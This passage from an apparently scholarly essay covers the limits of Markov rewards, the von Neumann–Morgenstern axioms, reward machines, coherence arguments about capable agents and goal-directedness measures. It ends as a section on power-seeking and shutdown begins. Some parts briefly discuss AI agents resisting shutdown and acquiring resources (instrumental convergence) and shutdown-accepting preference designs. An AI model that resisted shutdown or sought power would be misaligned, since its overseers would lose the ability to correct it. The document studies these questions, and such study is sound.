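Here ρ^π(s, a) is the expected number of times policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The designer knows the environment, so they can calculate these numbers. Each requirement that one policy be better than another is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

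To check that a reward makes every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one, it is enough to compare the acceptable policies with all their unacceptable neighbours, which differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. From any unacceptable policy, a series of one-state improvements leads to an optimal policy, which must be acceptable. The series therefore passes through a neighbour that is at least as good as the starting policy. Since every acceptable policy beats all the neighbours, it also beats the starting policy. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but two acceptable policies have at most 16 neighbours between them.

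The test takes polynomial time in the size of the environment and the task description, although a full ordering of policies can be exponentially long. This running time requires that rewards can take any numerical value. If only 0 and 1 are allowed, finding rewards that satisfy a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard.

To see how often tasks fail the test, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings. By default, the environments had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. The expressible share was higher under the weaker requirement, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Failures therefore also occur outside contrived examples, but designers do not pick tasks at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often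 a real task would fail.

They also tested one of the computed rewards in a 4×3 grid with a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they moved in a direction that could not lead into it and relied on slips to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, Q-learning with the computed reward quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour.

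### Constraints

In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes the expected return from one reward while keeping the expected returns from other rewards within limits. Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show that such goals can violate two of the vNM axioms. A van takes street L or street R at each step. Suppose L earns 1 in profit and −1 in safety, while R earns 0 in profit and 1 in safety.

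| Route | Profit | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | −2 |
| LR or RL | 1 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

The company wants to maximize expected profit while keeping expected safety at 0 or above. It ranks any lottery that meets this safety requirement above any that doesn't.

Independence fails first, because mixing the same third option into two others can reverse their order. An equal chance of RL and RR has an expected safety of 1, so it ranks above LL, which breaks the limit. When each is mixed half and half with RR, the first mixture has an expected profit of 0.25 and a safety of 1.5, while the second has a profit of 1 and a safety of 0. Both now meet the limit, so the second ranks higher because its profit is larger.

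These preferences also violate continuity. LR ranks above RR, and RR ranks above LL, so continuity requires some mixture of LR and LL to be exactly as good as RR. But any chance of LL brings the expected safety below 0.

Bowling and colleagues consider a related problem more serious. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the van has to take R twice or may choose its route. Before the toss, the best plan is to take L twice if the van may choose. This plan has an expected profit of 1 and an expected safety of 0. But once the toss has left the van free to choose, LL has a safety of −2, so the best permitted route is LR or RL. The best continuation depends on something that could have happened but didn't. Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom, Sequential Consistency, that rules this out. It follows from independence, and they think it is much harder to reject than independence.

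The objection is strongest when every run matters on its own. By contrast, a company with a thousand vans and a yearly limit on total emissions might reasonably let one van exceed its share because others stay below theirs. But it must then hold each van to the original plan and not reapply the limit partway through a route.

### Several objectives

A designer may want to balance several things, such as the safety, punctuality and energy use of a self-driving taxi. If each has its own reward, the designer can rank policies by some rule based on their expected returns from these rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

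The proof again uses linearity. The return from the single reward is a linear function of the discounted visits ρ^π, so if it depends on those visits only through J₁, …, J_k, it must be a weighted sum of J₁, …, J_k, up to a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar result in 1955, showing that under certain conditions a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

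Many plausible rules are not weighted sums. Skalse and Abate show that none of the following four rules can be reduced to a single reward, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the target. The last column lists the vNM axioms that each rule can violate.

| Rule | Ranking of policies | Axioms broken |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By J₁, with J₂ used only to break exact ties | Continuity |
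| Worst case | By the lowest of the J's | Independence |
| Counting targets | By how many of the J's reach their targets | Independence, continuity |
| Constraint | By J₂ among policies whose J₁ reaches its target | Independence, continuity |

For the worst-case rule, suppose a courier serves two villages. Serving only one gives that village an expected return of 10 and the other 0, while dividing the time equally gives each village 5. Equal division has the best worst case. Under a weighted sum of the returns, however, equal division scores the average of the two single-village options, so it can't score higher than both.

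A Markov reward may be unable to express even a plain sum of objectives if they have different discount factors. Skalse and Abate attribute this result to Pitis and colleagues (2022). With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the second objective's weight relative to the first falls to about 0.3% of its initial value after ten steps, so the best action in the same state can change over time.

### Risk

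Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has a higher mean. An objective can build in this caution by subtracting a multiple of the return's variance from its mean. Bowling and colleagues describe a case in which the agent first receives a random reward, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always produces a total of 1, which scores 1. The agent must remember the first reward to do this, so no memoryless policy is optimal.

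Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to Temporal γ-Indifference and suggest adding the missing information to the state. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) instead says that independence rules out risk-sensitive goals. A variance penalty does violate independence. It ranks a sure total of 2 above a sure total of 1, but if we mix each half and half with a sure total of 1, the scores are 0.75 and 1, which reverses the order. Adding the first reward to the state lets the agent carry out the best policy, but no reward on the larger state ranks all policies, including randomized ones, in the same order as the penalty.

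By contrast, an agent that maximizes the expected value of a concave function of the return, such as its logarithm, has an ordinary trajectory utility and satisfies all the vNM axioms. Any failure therefore comes from the additional condition for a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order have returns that differ only by a positive affine transformation. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the logarithm or square root of the original return.

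Two features of the theorem limit its reach. The discount factor must be fixed. Suppose the agent is risk-averse with utility u = 1 − e^(−αG), where α is positive and G is the undiscounted sum of rewards. At α = 0.1, the sure 5 has a utility of 0.39 and the gamble an expected utility of 0.33. This utility satisfies

u(t·h) = [1 − e^(−αr(t))] + e^(−αr(t)) u(h)

which is the form in the Markov Reward Theorem with a discount of e^(−αr(t)). As long as rewards are not negative, this discount is at most 1, and a Markov reward with transition-dependent discounting expresses the preference exactly.

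The theorem also covers all conceivable trajectories, including those the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, a Markov reward can express any transformation of the return. A language model's partial answers form such a tree, so a developer who scores complete answers can replace the score with its logarithm and still have a Markov reward.

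### Incomparable values

Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of options. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared. Chang points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, but has to be greater in some respect, such as mass or length.

Someone can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. A person who is indifferent between two jobs will take the first if it comes with an extra £100, but a person who cannot compare the jobs may still be unable to compare them after the raise. A single number per option can't represent this kind of gap in preferences, because if neither option is better, their numbers must be equal, and adding anything of value to one of them breaks the tie. Some proposals for making AI systems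 accept shutdown depend on preferences with such gaps.

### What the agent could have done

Skalse and Abate also identify goals they call modal, which concern what is possible and not only what happens. One example is that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it does.

In any one environment, a designer can express this goal by penalizing entry into every state from which there is no way back. The vNM axioms don't rule this out. But which states those are depends on the transitions. If someone installs a gate on the courier's path that locks once the courier has passed through, the old rewards no longer express the goal. Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward expresses a modal goal in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on the transitions. The preferences that Bowling and colleagues consider make no reference to the environment,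 so a modal goal can't be stated in their framework, and the axioms don't apply to it.

Modal goals matter because designers often train agents in simulations and want them to behave well elsewhere. If the simulator contains an error, an agent instructed to avoid states from which an accident is likely may behave better outside the simulator than an agent instructed to avoid accidents.

### Adding memory to the reward

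A Markov reward can express the preference for different chimes once the agent's state includes the last chime played, just as it could express "trample only if already late" once we split Depot into two states. Storing the whole history would make the number of states grow quickly.

A reward machine stores only the part of the past that matters for the reward. It is a small automaton that reads events as they happen, moves between a few internal states and outputs a reward at each move. For the chimes, three internal states are enough:

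| Internal state | If the courier plays chime 1 | If the courier plays chime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No chime yet | Reward 0, go to "last was 1" | Reward 0, go to "last was 2" |
| Last was 1 | Reward 0, stay | Reward 1, go to "last was 2" |
| Last was 2 | Reward 1, go to "last was 1" | Reward 0, stay |

With γ = 0.9, both acceptable policies now have a return of 9 and the other two have a return of 0.

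*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives a richer example, in which a robot must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and then take it to a market. The reward machine's states correspond to having nothing, having the equipment, carrying gold, carrying platinum and being finished. On reaching the market, the robot earns 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum, but only if it found the equipment first. Stepping into a trap ends the run with no reward.

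If we treat each pair of environment state and machine state as one state, the reward is Markov again and ordinary Q-learning applies. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) uses this construction to prove that its learning method converges. In the paper's office grid of 165 cells, a robot has to visit two offices in order and then return to its starting point. A machine for this task needs four states, so the combined problem has 660 states. The machine also speeds up learning, because the learner can work out what reward a move would have earned in each machine state and update its estimates for all of them after a single move.

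A reward machine takes events as input, and usually a person has to write a function that detects them. Krug and Neider call this a technical obstacle to using standard environments, so their machines use formulas that check the environment's state, for example whether a coordinate lies in a certain range. The algorithm can also learn the machine from experience, revising its current version whenever a run contradicts it. Noisy rewards make this harder, because an ordinary machine either can't fit them or has to become very large to do so. Corazza and colleagues therefore let the machine output a probability distribution instead of a fixed number.

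A reward machine has finitely many internal states, so it cannot count without limit. For instance, it can't check that the courier has left as many parcels at one house as at the other over an unlimited run, though a running total can. Abel and Ho point to work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) on stock-augmented decisions, in which the state includes a "stock" that tracks the return so far. This allows goals such as keeping a return within a given range. But a stock can take any numerical value, so the state space becomes continuous even if the original one was a small table.

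### Objectives beyond a single reward

Memory doesn't help when the goal breaks independence, continuity or completeness. Some methods therefore change what the agent maximizes.

A constrained MDP keeps the limit separate from the main reward. A weighted sum can't replace it, as the van example shows. If the weight on safety is below 0.5, L scores higher at every step, and if it is above 0.5, R does. At exactly 0.5 the two streets tie, so LL scores as high as any other route even though it breaks the limit. Under a separate constraint, a van that sees the same state at both steps and has no memory should choose L with probability 0.5, which gives an expected profit of 1 and an expected safety of 0. The best memoryless policy here has to randomize, unlike in an ordinary MDP.

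Other methods keep a vector of rewards and apply a nonlinear function s, either to the expected returns or to the returns of each run before averaging. In the example of the two villages, suppose a coin toss at the start of each run decides which village the courier serves, and s is the lower of the two returns. Applying s to the expected returns gives the plan a value of 5, which suits a designer who wants fairness on average. A designer who wants fairness in every run needs to apply s to each run and then average, which gives the plan a value of 0 because one village gets nothing in every run.

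Skalse and Abate suggest that policy gradients could optimize any smooth function of the expected returns. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that this is difficult in practice, because sampled runs do not directly give unbiased gradient estimates when the function is applied outside the expectation.

GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single reward with a probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose half the people who send a language model a certain prompt want answer A and half want answer B. Averaging their rewards gives both answers a score of 0.5, so a model that always answers A is optimal. Under the new objective, the model samples several answers, a reward function is drawn at random from the distribution, and only the best answer under that function counts. With two answers,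 always choosing A scores 0.5 on average, while choosing A or B with equal probability each time scores 0.75. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that if the reward functions are equally likely and each has its own single correct answer, the only optimal policy gives all the correct answers equal probability.

By contrast, a bonus for randomness leads the policy to give some probability to bad answers too. However, the new method needs more information, because someone has to supply the distribution over reward functions. The goal can also depend on the number of draws. If 80% of people want A, the best policy answers A 80% of the time with two draws but only two-thirds of the time with three.

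*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. Reward machines, long-run average reward, temporal logic (formulas such as "eventually reach the goal"), objectives with a regularization term, and nonlinear functions of Markov rewards can each express a task that the other four cannot. Some formalisms can express everything below them in the ranking, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is tractable to optimize in general.

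### Whether goals ought to satisfy the axioms

One response to all these examples is that a goal that breaks the axioms is a bad goal. Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences, and they defend independence partly through Sequential Consistency. Psychologists have found that people systematically violate expected utility theory, but Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave when they pursue a goal is a separate matter from whether the goal itself can be stated rationally.

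Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan draw a more cautious lesson from the same theorem. Because a Markov reward can only express goals that satisfy five axioms, they argue that designers should ask each time whether those axioms are appropriate. They want researchers to consider other ways to express goals, such as preferences, but they do not reject the reward hypothesis.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not the right foundation for alignment, because people construct them from reasons and values. In their view, expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and it does not address which preferences are acceptable. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. A general assistant, they say, should instead meet standards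 that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated.

The defence works better for some axioms than for others. Sequential Consistency is a good reason to accept independence when each run matters separately, but a weaker one when a limit applies to a whole fleet. It gives no reason to accept completeness, since someone who can't compare two careers has not contradicted themselves. Temporal γ-Indifference is hardly a requirement of rationality, because a person can coherently want different chimes at two houses.

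This matters in practice because developers often learn rewards from human judgments. Skalse and Abate, as well as Subramani and colleagues, warn that most methods for doing so assume a Markov reward. Suppose people compare pairs of two-visit runs and always prefer the run with different chimes. A developer fits a Markov reward to their answers by applying the formula commonly used for reward models to each run's total reward. If every pair of an acceptable and an unacceptable run appears equally often, the best fit gives both chimes the same reward at each house. The learned reward then gives each run in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, even though people's answers were perfectly consistent.

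## Whether capable agents must have a utility over outcomes

A designer's goal may or may not satisfy the vNM axioms, but some alignment researchers expect sufficiently capable agents to satisfy them whatever their designers intended, because violating them is wasteful. If they are right, we can predict, without knowing how such an agent works inside, that it maximizes expected utility. How informative this prediction is depends on what the utility is a function of.

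### Why optimization might remove incoherent choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A traveller prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for a taxi to the preferred city each time. After three rides the traveller is back in Berkeley and $150 poorer. Staying in Berkeley would have been better if the traveller values money. Such a plan is dominated, meaning that another plan is at least as good in every respect the agent cares about and better in at least one.

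An agent that violates independence can also waste money. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with only a one-in-ten chance of going ahead. Suppose someone with these preferences holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to swap it for the 9% chance of $5 million. A die roll then determines whether the gamble goes ahead. If it does, the person now has a 90% chance of $5 million and pays another cent to swap back to $1 million for certain.

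Yudkowsky expects strong optimization to remove such losses. The agent may notice the wasted fares and revise its preferences, its programmers may intervene, or reinforcement learning may favour policies that keep the money. None of this requires anyone to know the axioms. He concludes that people should not expect to predict any large violation of them in a highly optimized agent. No real agent has enough computation to be perfectly coherent, but an advanced agent can find and fix flaws that a human can easily foresee.

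Arbital also lists loopholes. Some violations may not harm the agent, and training might fail to correct one particular kind. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms with a lot of computing power and preventing the system from modifying itself.

The argument assumes that the agent wants something. In another essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Suppose the administrator accepts every option that saves more than one life per $500,000 and rejects every option that saves fewer. These choices fit a price of $500,000 per life. If no single price fits the administrator's choices, moving money between options would save more lives (leaving aside options too large for the budget). The argument shows only that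 someone who wants to save as many lives as possible must trade money for lives at a consistent rate. It does not show that the administrator should want to save lives, or that all lives should count equally.

### A utility that fits any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that some utility function fits any behaviour whatsoever. Take any policy that picks one action after each history h, and define

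U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy can earn per step. This is the history-based version of giving the courier +1 for each prescribed action. It can fail if the agent's actions can end the run. For example, if the prescribed action is for a robot to switch itself off at once, obeying earns 1, while disobeying at first and then obeying for two more steps earns 2. Setting the utility to 0 at every step after the first deviation fixes this.

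Shah's examples include a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". Both maximize a utility of this kind and, judged by their own standards, nobody can exploit them, but neither pursues a goal in the ordinary sense. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a property shared by all behaviour cannot imply that an AI is dangerous, because not all behaviour is dangerous.

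Shah still thinks people are likely to build goal-directed agents, but the reasons to expect this have to come from facts about how people build agents, not from the axioms alone.

### World-states and world-trajectories

Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked what it would mean for observed behaviour to be coherent. The vNM axioms concern preferences at a single moment between outcomes of which only one can happen, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about a series of choices over time. Ngo considers two ways to extend the axioms:

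- Outcomes are world-states, snapshots of the universe at one instant. Behaviour is coherent if we can give each state a fixed value such that the agent always maximizes the value of the next state plus the expected value of the best continuation. This is a Bellman equation.
- Outcomes are world-trajectories, the entire course of the universe from beginning to end. No behaviour is ever incoherent, because some utility function always ranks the trajectories with exactly these choices highest.

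The taxi circle is incoherent under the first definition if the traveller could have stayed put, but under the second it only shows that the traveller likes travelling in a circle. Writing the example as an MDP with one state per city makes the difference between the definitions clear.

| What the utility depends on | Can endless circling be optimal? |
|---|---|
| The city and the money at the end | No. Staying put leads to the same city with more money. |
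| The city at each step, minus fares | No. Circling earns the average value of the three cities minus the fares, and staying in the best city earns more. |
| Each transition, minus fares | Yes, for example if every ride is worth $60 to the traveller. |
| The whole trajectory | Yes |

An ordinary MDP attaches rewards to transitions, so travelling in a circle can be optimal. The circle is a mistake only if the traveller cares about being in cities and not about travelling between them.

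Ngo knows of no theorem that supports this assumption and raises three problems for the first definition. One is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo does not press this point, because a highly capable agent would have good reason to preserve its utility function.

More seriously, the definition excludes reasonable goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. Records of whether anyone read it in earlier years may be missing or false, so the state of the world at a single time cannot determine whether the author succeeded. A reward machine could track this goal with one internal state for "read every year so far" and another for "missed a year", but that memory would belong to whoever computes the reward and need not exist anywhere in the world. Ngo adds that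 people who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously also seem to care about trajectories, and that almost everyone does so to some extent.

The third problem is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If the returned state F′ counts as different from the original state F, the traveller never faced the same choice twice, and the first definition rules out as little as the second. To avoid this, we have to group states by the features that humans consider important, but the axioms do not require an agent to group them that way.

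Ngo concluded that researchers should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead use Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness. In a later note, Ngo stood by the broad argument but was no longer confident that the two definitions are useful.

### A theorem about final states

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell proved a small theorem showing that coherence restricts behaviour once we fix what the utility depends on. Their setting is an MDP with a fixed number of steps and no chance events. The agent sees the full state, and only the final state has a utility u.

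Suppose the traveller can reach any of the three cities in one step, pays no fares, and cares only about the city at the end. Under the policy "always stay where you are", a traveller who starts in Berkeley ends there, even though San Jose was available. If the policy is optimal, u(Berkeley) must be at least u(San Jose). A traveller who starts in San Jose also stays there, so u(San Jose) must be at least u(Berkeley), and the two are equal. The same holds for every pair, so the policy is optimal only if all three cities are equally good.

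| Policy | Final-state utilities for which it is optimal |
|---|---|
| Go to Berkeley and stay there | Any utility with no city above Berkeley |
| Always stay where you are | Only equal utility for all cities |
| Always ride to the next city in the circle | Only equal utility for all cities |

The general proof uses the same comparison. For each state and time, let f be the final state that the policy reaches from there, and let g be any other final state that it could have reached. The policy is optimal from every state and time exactly when u(f) ≥ u(g) for every such pair. We can draw an arrow from f to g for each pair. If the policy is optimal and chains of arrows connect two final states in both directions, those states must have the same utility. So if such chains lead from every final state to every other, all final states must have the same utility.

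Otherwise, we group final states that lie on a loop together. This leaves at least two groups, and the arrows between them form no loops, so we can number the groups so that every arrow between groups leads from a higher number to a lower one. If we set each final state's utility to its group's number, the utility is not constant and the policy is optimal for it. A policy is therefore optimal only for constant utilities exactly when we can get from any final state to any other by following arrows.

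The theorem's choices come from the environment itself, so it does not depend on anyone offering the agent bad trades. It also doesn't require perfect optimality. If a policy is always within 0.1 of the best achievable utility, each arrow means that g is at most 0.1 better than f. If the policy is to always stay, the utilities of any two cities differ by at most 0.1.

The assumption of zero reward before the end is essential, as Wentworth and Lorell point out. If earlier steps can have any reward, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding its actions enough to outweigh everything that follows. Even a penalty of 1 per move, for a traveller who dislikes travelling, is enough to make "always stay" optimal. They compare goals to electric charges, because a field can have any shape where there are charges but only some shapes in empty space. Similarly, coherence restricts what an agent does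 far away from the things it cares about directly. Only an agent that makes long-term plans therefore has to look like a maximizer of something distant.

The theorem also depends on different paths leading to the same state. Suppose a visitor can enter a building by the front or side door and then walk to prize room A or B. A policy that goes to A from the front door and to B from the side door is optimal only if the two rooms are equally good. If the final state also records which door the visitor used, there are four final states, and the policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to "front, A" and "side, B" and 0 to the other two.

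If every state records its whole history, the states form a tree and the theorem rules out nothing, because any policy that picks one action in each state is optimal for some utility that ranks all final states without ties. We can construct this utility by listing the final states in order, always following the branch the policy picks first, and giving those listed earlier a higher utility. A language model's partial answers form a tree like this, so the theorem doesn't restrict how a model writes when only the finished text has a utility.

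Whether the physical world is a tree depends on how finely we describe it. Ngo notes that if the laws of physics are reversible, the present state in principle contains all the information about the past, so preferences over states have the same problem as preferences over trajectories. At the scale people care about, different paths can lead to the same state. For example, an agent that cares only about what a ledger shows in 2050 could ignore it for decades and then alter the entries, which wouldn't satisfy an agent that cares about the events the ledger records.

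Finally, the proof assumes that the agent can see the state. If part of the state is hidden, an agent may leave a good place for a worse one and come back to gather information. To an observer who tracks only its location, this looks like the taxi circle. Ngo therefore counts the agent's memories as part of the state when discussing coherence. This is similar to using belief states to solve a POMDP, but two paths are less likely to lead to the same state when it includes memories. Wentworth and Lorell say uncertainty about the current state breaks their proof, and they leave that case open.

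### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley challenged an earlier step, the claim that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility risks choosing a dominated strategy. He argues that no theorem establishes this, including those that people usually cite. The vNM theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can lose money for certain, but only if its beliefs violate the rules of probability. The complete class theorem also concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

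Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose someone can't compare a teaching job with a legal job, even if the teaching job comes with a £100 bonus. They might trade the teaching job with the bonus for the legal job, then trade the legal job for the teaching job without the bonus. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they end up £100 worse off.

An agent can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the teaching job with the bonus, the person can keep the legal job but can't take the teaching job without the bonus. Thornley argues that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Here, the rule would force the person to act against their preferences only if the legal job were worse than the teaching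 job without the bonus. But then the legal job would also be worse than the teaching job with the bonus, and the person would have had no reason to give that up.

Shah replied that theorems always have assumptions and that it is easy to prove one about exploitation. Suppose an agent assigns a price to every switch between two worlds and never loses money overall on a series of switches that ends where it started. If it would pay to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand money to move from the third back to the first, because otherwise it would lose money over the three moves. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is a much weaker requirement than expected-utility maximization.

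Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a 2022 book on arguments of this kind, objected that a rational choice should depend only on the options still available, so once the teaching job with the bonus is gone, it should not matter that it was ever on offer. Thornley answered that the question is what advanced agents will do, not what is rational, and that an agent may well follow a rule that protects it from loss. Another objection was that an agent following the rule ends up behaving as if it had a complete ranking after it has turned down many options. Thornley agreed, but said that this could take a very long time or never happen.

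The rule makes the agent's choice between the same two jobs depend on which options it has turned down, so in an MDP its policy is not memoryless unless the state includes those options. Gustafsson's principle is similar to memorylessness, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had to add to the vNM axioms. Thornley's argument thus allows for a capable agent that avoids dominated strategies without maximizing any final-state utility.

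### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but argues that coherence still changes how likely different behaviours are. Her argument depends on distinguishing an agent's behaviour from the preferences that produce it. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

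Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one that adds morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 would have bought. Some utility function makes this sequence optimal, but if the assistant actually values money and gym access, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and competition may favour assistants that waste less.

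Grace expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed on average. An agent that sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue balls and sometimes fifteen will probably settle on a figure in between, and is unlikely to come to want one exact sequence of trades. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and the argument does not obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

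Grace's conclusion also depends on what the agent wants at the start. She expects AI systems to care about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and an agent that starts out wanting these things will probably become better at getting them. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about training.

More recently, Yudkowsky has argued that training supplies the missing premise, because almost any reinforcement learning environment that scores later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, just as evolution did. Critics replied that this argument has two parts, first that the agent cares about outcomes, and second that an agent that cares about outcomes and is good at achieving them will look like a utility maximizer. Language models are now commonly trained with checkers that score results, which is a good reason to believe the first part, but developers chose this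 kind of training and could choose differently.

One critic described a class of teenagers playing a pretend stock market who want only to make the prices show funny numbers. They pass up easy profits, which is not a mistake given what they want. The response was that such players soon run out of money, so coherent traders end up setting the prices. Both points seem right. The market selects for coherence, but only because it removes players who run out of money.

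Training on outcomes likewise penalizes waste only if waste affects the score. With γ = 1, no penalty per step and no limit on steps, a detour before a correct answer doesn't lower the score, just as waiting at Path didn't lower the courier's return. Training also puts no direct pressure on how agents treat things the checker doesn't measure, such as files that a program's tests never touch. Outcome training is thus a reason to expect agents to pursue scored outcomes consistently in situations like those they trained on, which is a weaker claim than that they have a utility over the state of the whole world.

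### Measuring coherence in policies

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, try to measure how goal-directed a policy is by how much better we can predict an agent's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a particular utility. For each level of that utility, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then compare the policy that best predicts the agent's actions with random guessing.

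In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's move is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't change the score.

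The score depends on which utility we test. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for wanting cheese but 0.69 for wanting to be on the left. MacDermott and colleagues extend the measure to unknown goals by searching over a set of utility functions. If the set includes utilities like Shah's, every policy that always picks the same action in a given situation gets the maximum score, so the measure can be informative only if the set excludes them.

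Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead ask whether a policy looks like the solution to a randomly chosen reward function. Their measure is

G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward) / P(π | random policy)

They estimate it by training a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a policy a 0.8 probability of being optimal for some random reward, the policy's score is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A variant draws sparse rewards, which are zero or near zero for most transitions. This favours simple goals and makes it harder to explain a policy by rewarding every move it makes.

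One experiment used 10,000 MDPs with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which every state has an action that stays there. Half of the policies were optimal for sparse random rewards, and the other half were random. The most useful feature for telling them apart was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. The next most useful was how many states the policy could reach directly from the states it visited. Both features also appear in theorems about power-seeking. But the measure depends heavily on the environment. When the transition probabilities were random, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different optimal policies, so little distinguished them from random ones.

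Xu and Rivera also tested the method on Taxi, a game with 500 states and six actions in which the player picks up and delivers a passenger. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, for 10,000 episodes each, and classifiers learned to distinguish the two groups well. To test whether the classifiers were measuring coherence, they took policies trained on the normal game and changed 70–80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The altered policies were no longer optimal for any value function that satisfies the Bellman equation with zero immediate reward, which is Wentworth's condition for long-term coherence.

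An earlier post from the same project, *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, used slightly different training rewards and reported that ratings in this test matched expectations. It also found that ratings began to fall after taxis had trained for more than 10,000 episodes, although more training should not make a taxi less coherent. In the later paper, the altered policies got about the same ratings as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same when Xu and Rivera swapped every action for another, which changed where the taxi drove but not where it stayed still. They concluded that their classifiers were not measuring Wentworth's kind of coherence.

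Their experiment with a language model has a similar limitation. They fine-tuned three versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, computing the loss on one token, ten tokens or all tokens of each answer. A classifier using the model's internal activations could tell the versions apart, even on a second set of problems. But all three versions learned to predict the same kind of text, so the classifier may have detected only how much of each answer the loss covered.

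## What MDPs say about power and shutdown

Many alignment researchers expect to predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing which utility function it maximizes, because some things are useful for almost any goal. A robot can't deliver parcels or count them while switched off, so a robot with either goal has a reason to stay on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this idea instrumental convergence, and his examples include self-preservation and acquiring resources. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made the idea precise for MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

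### Counting the goals that favour each action

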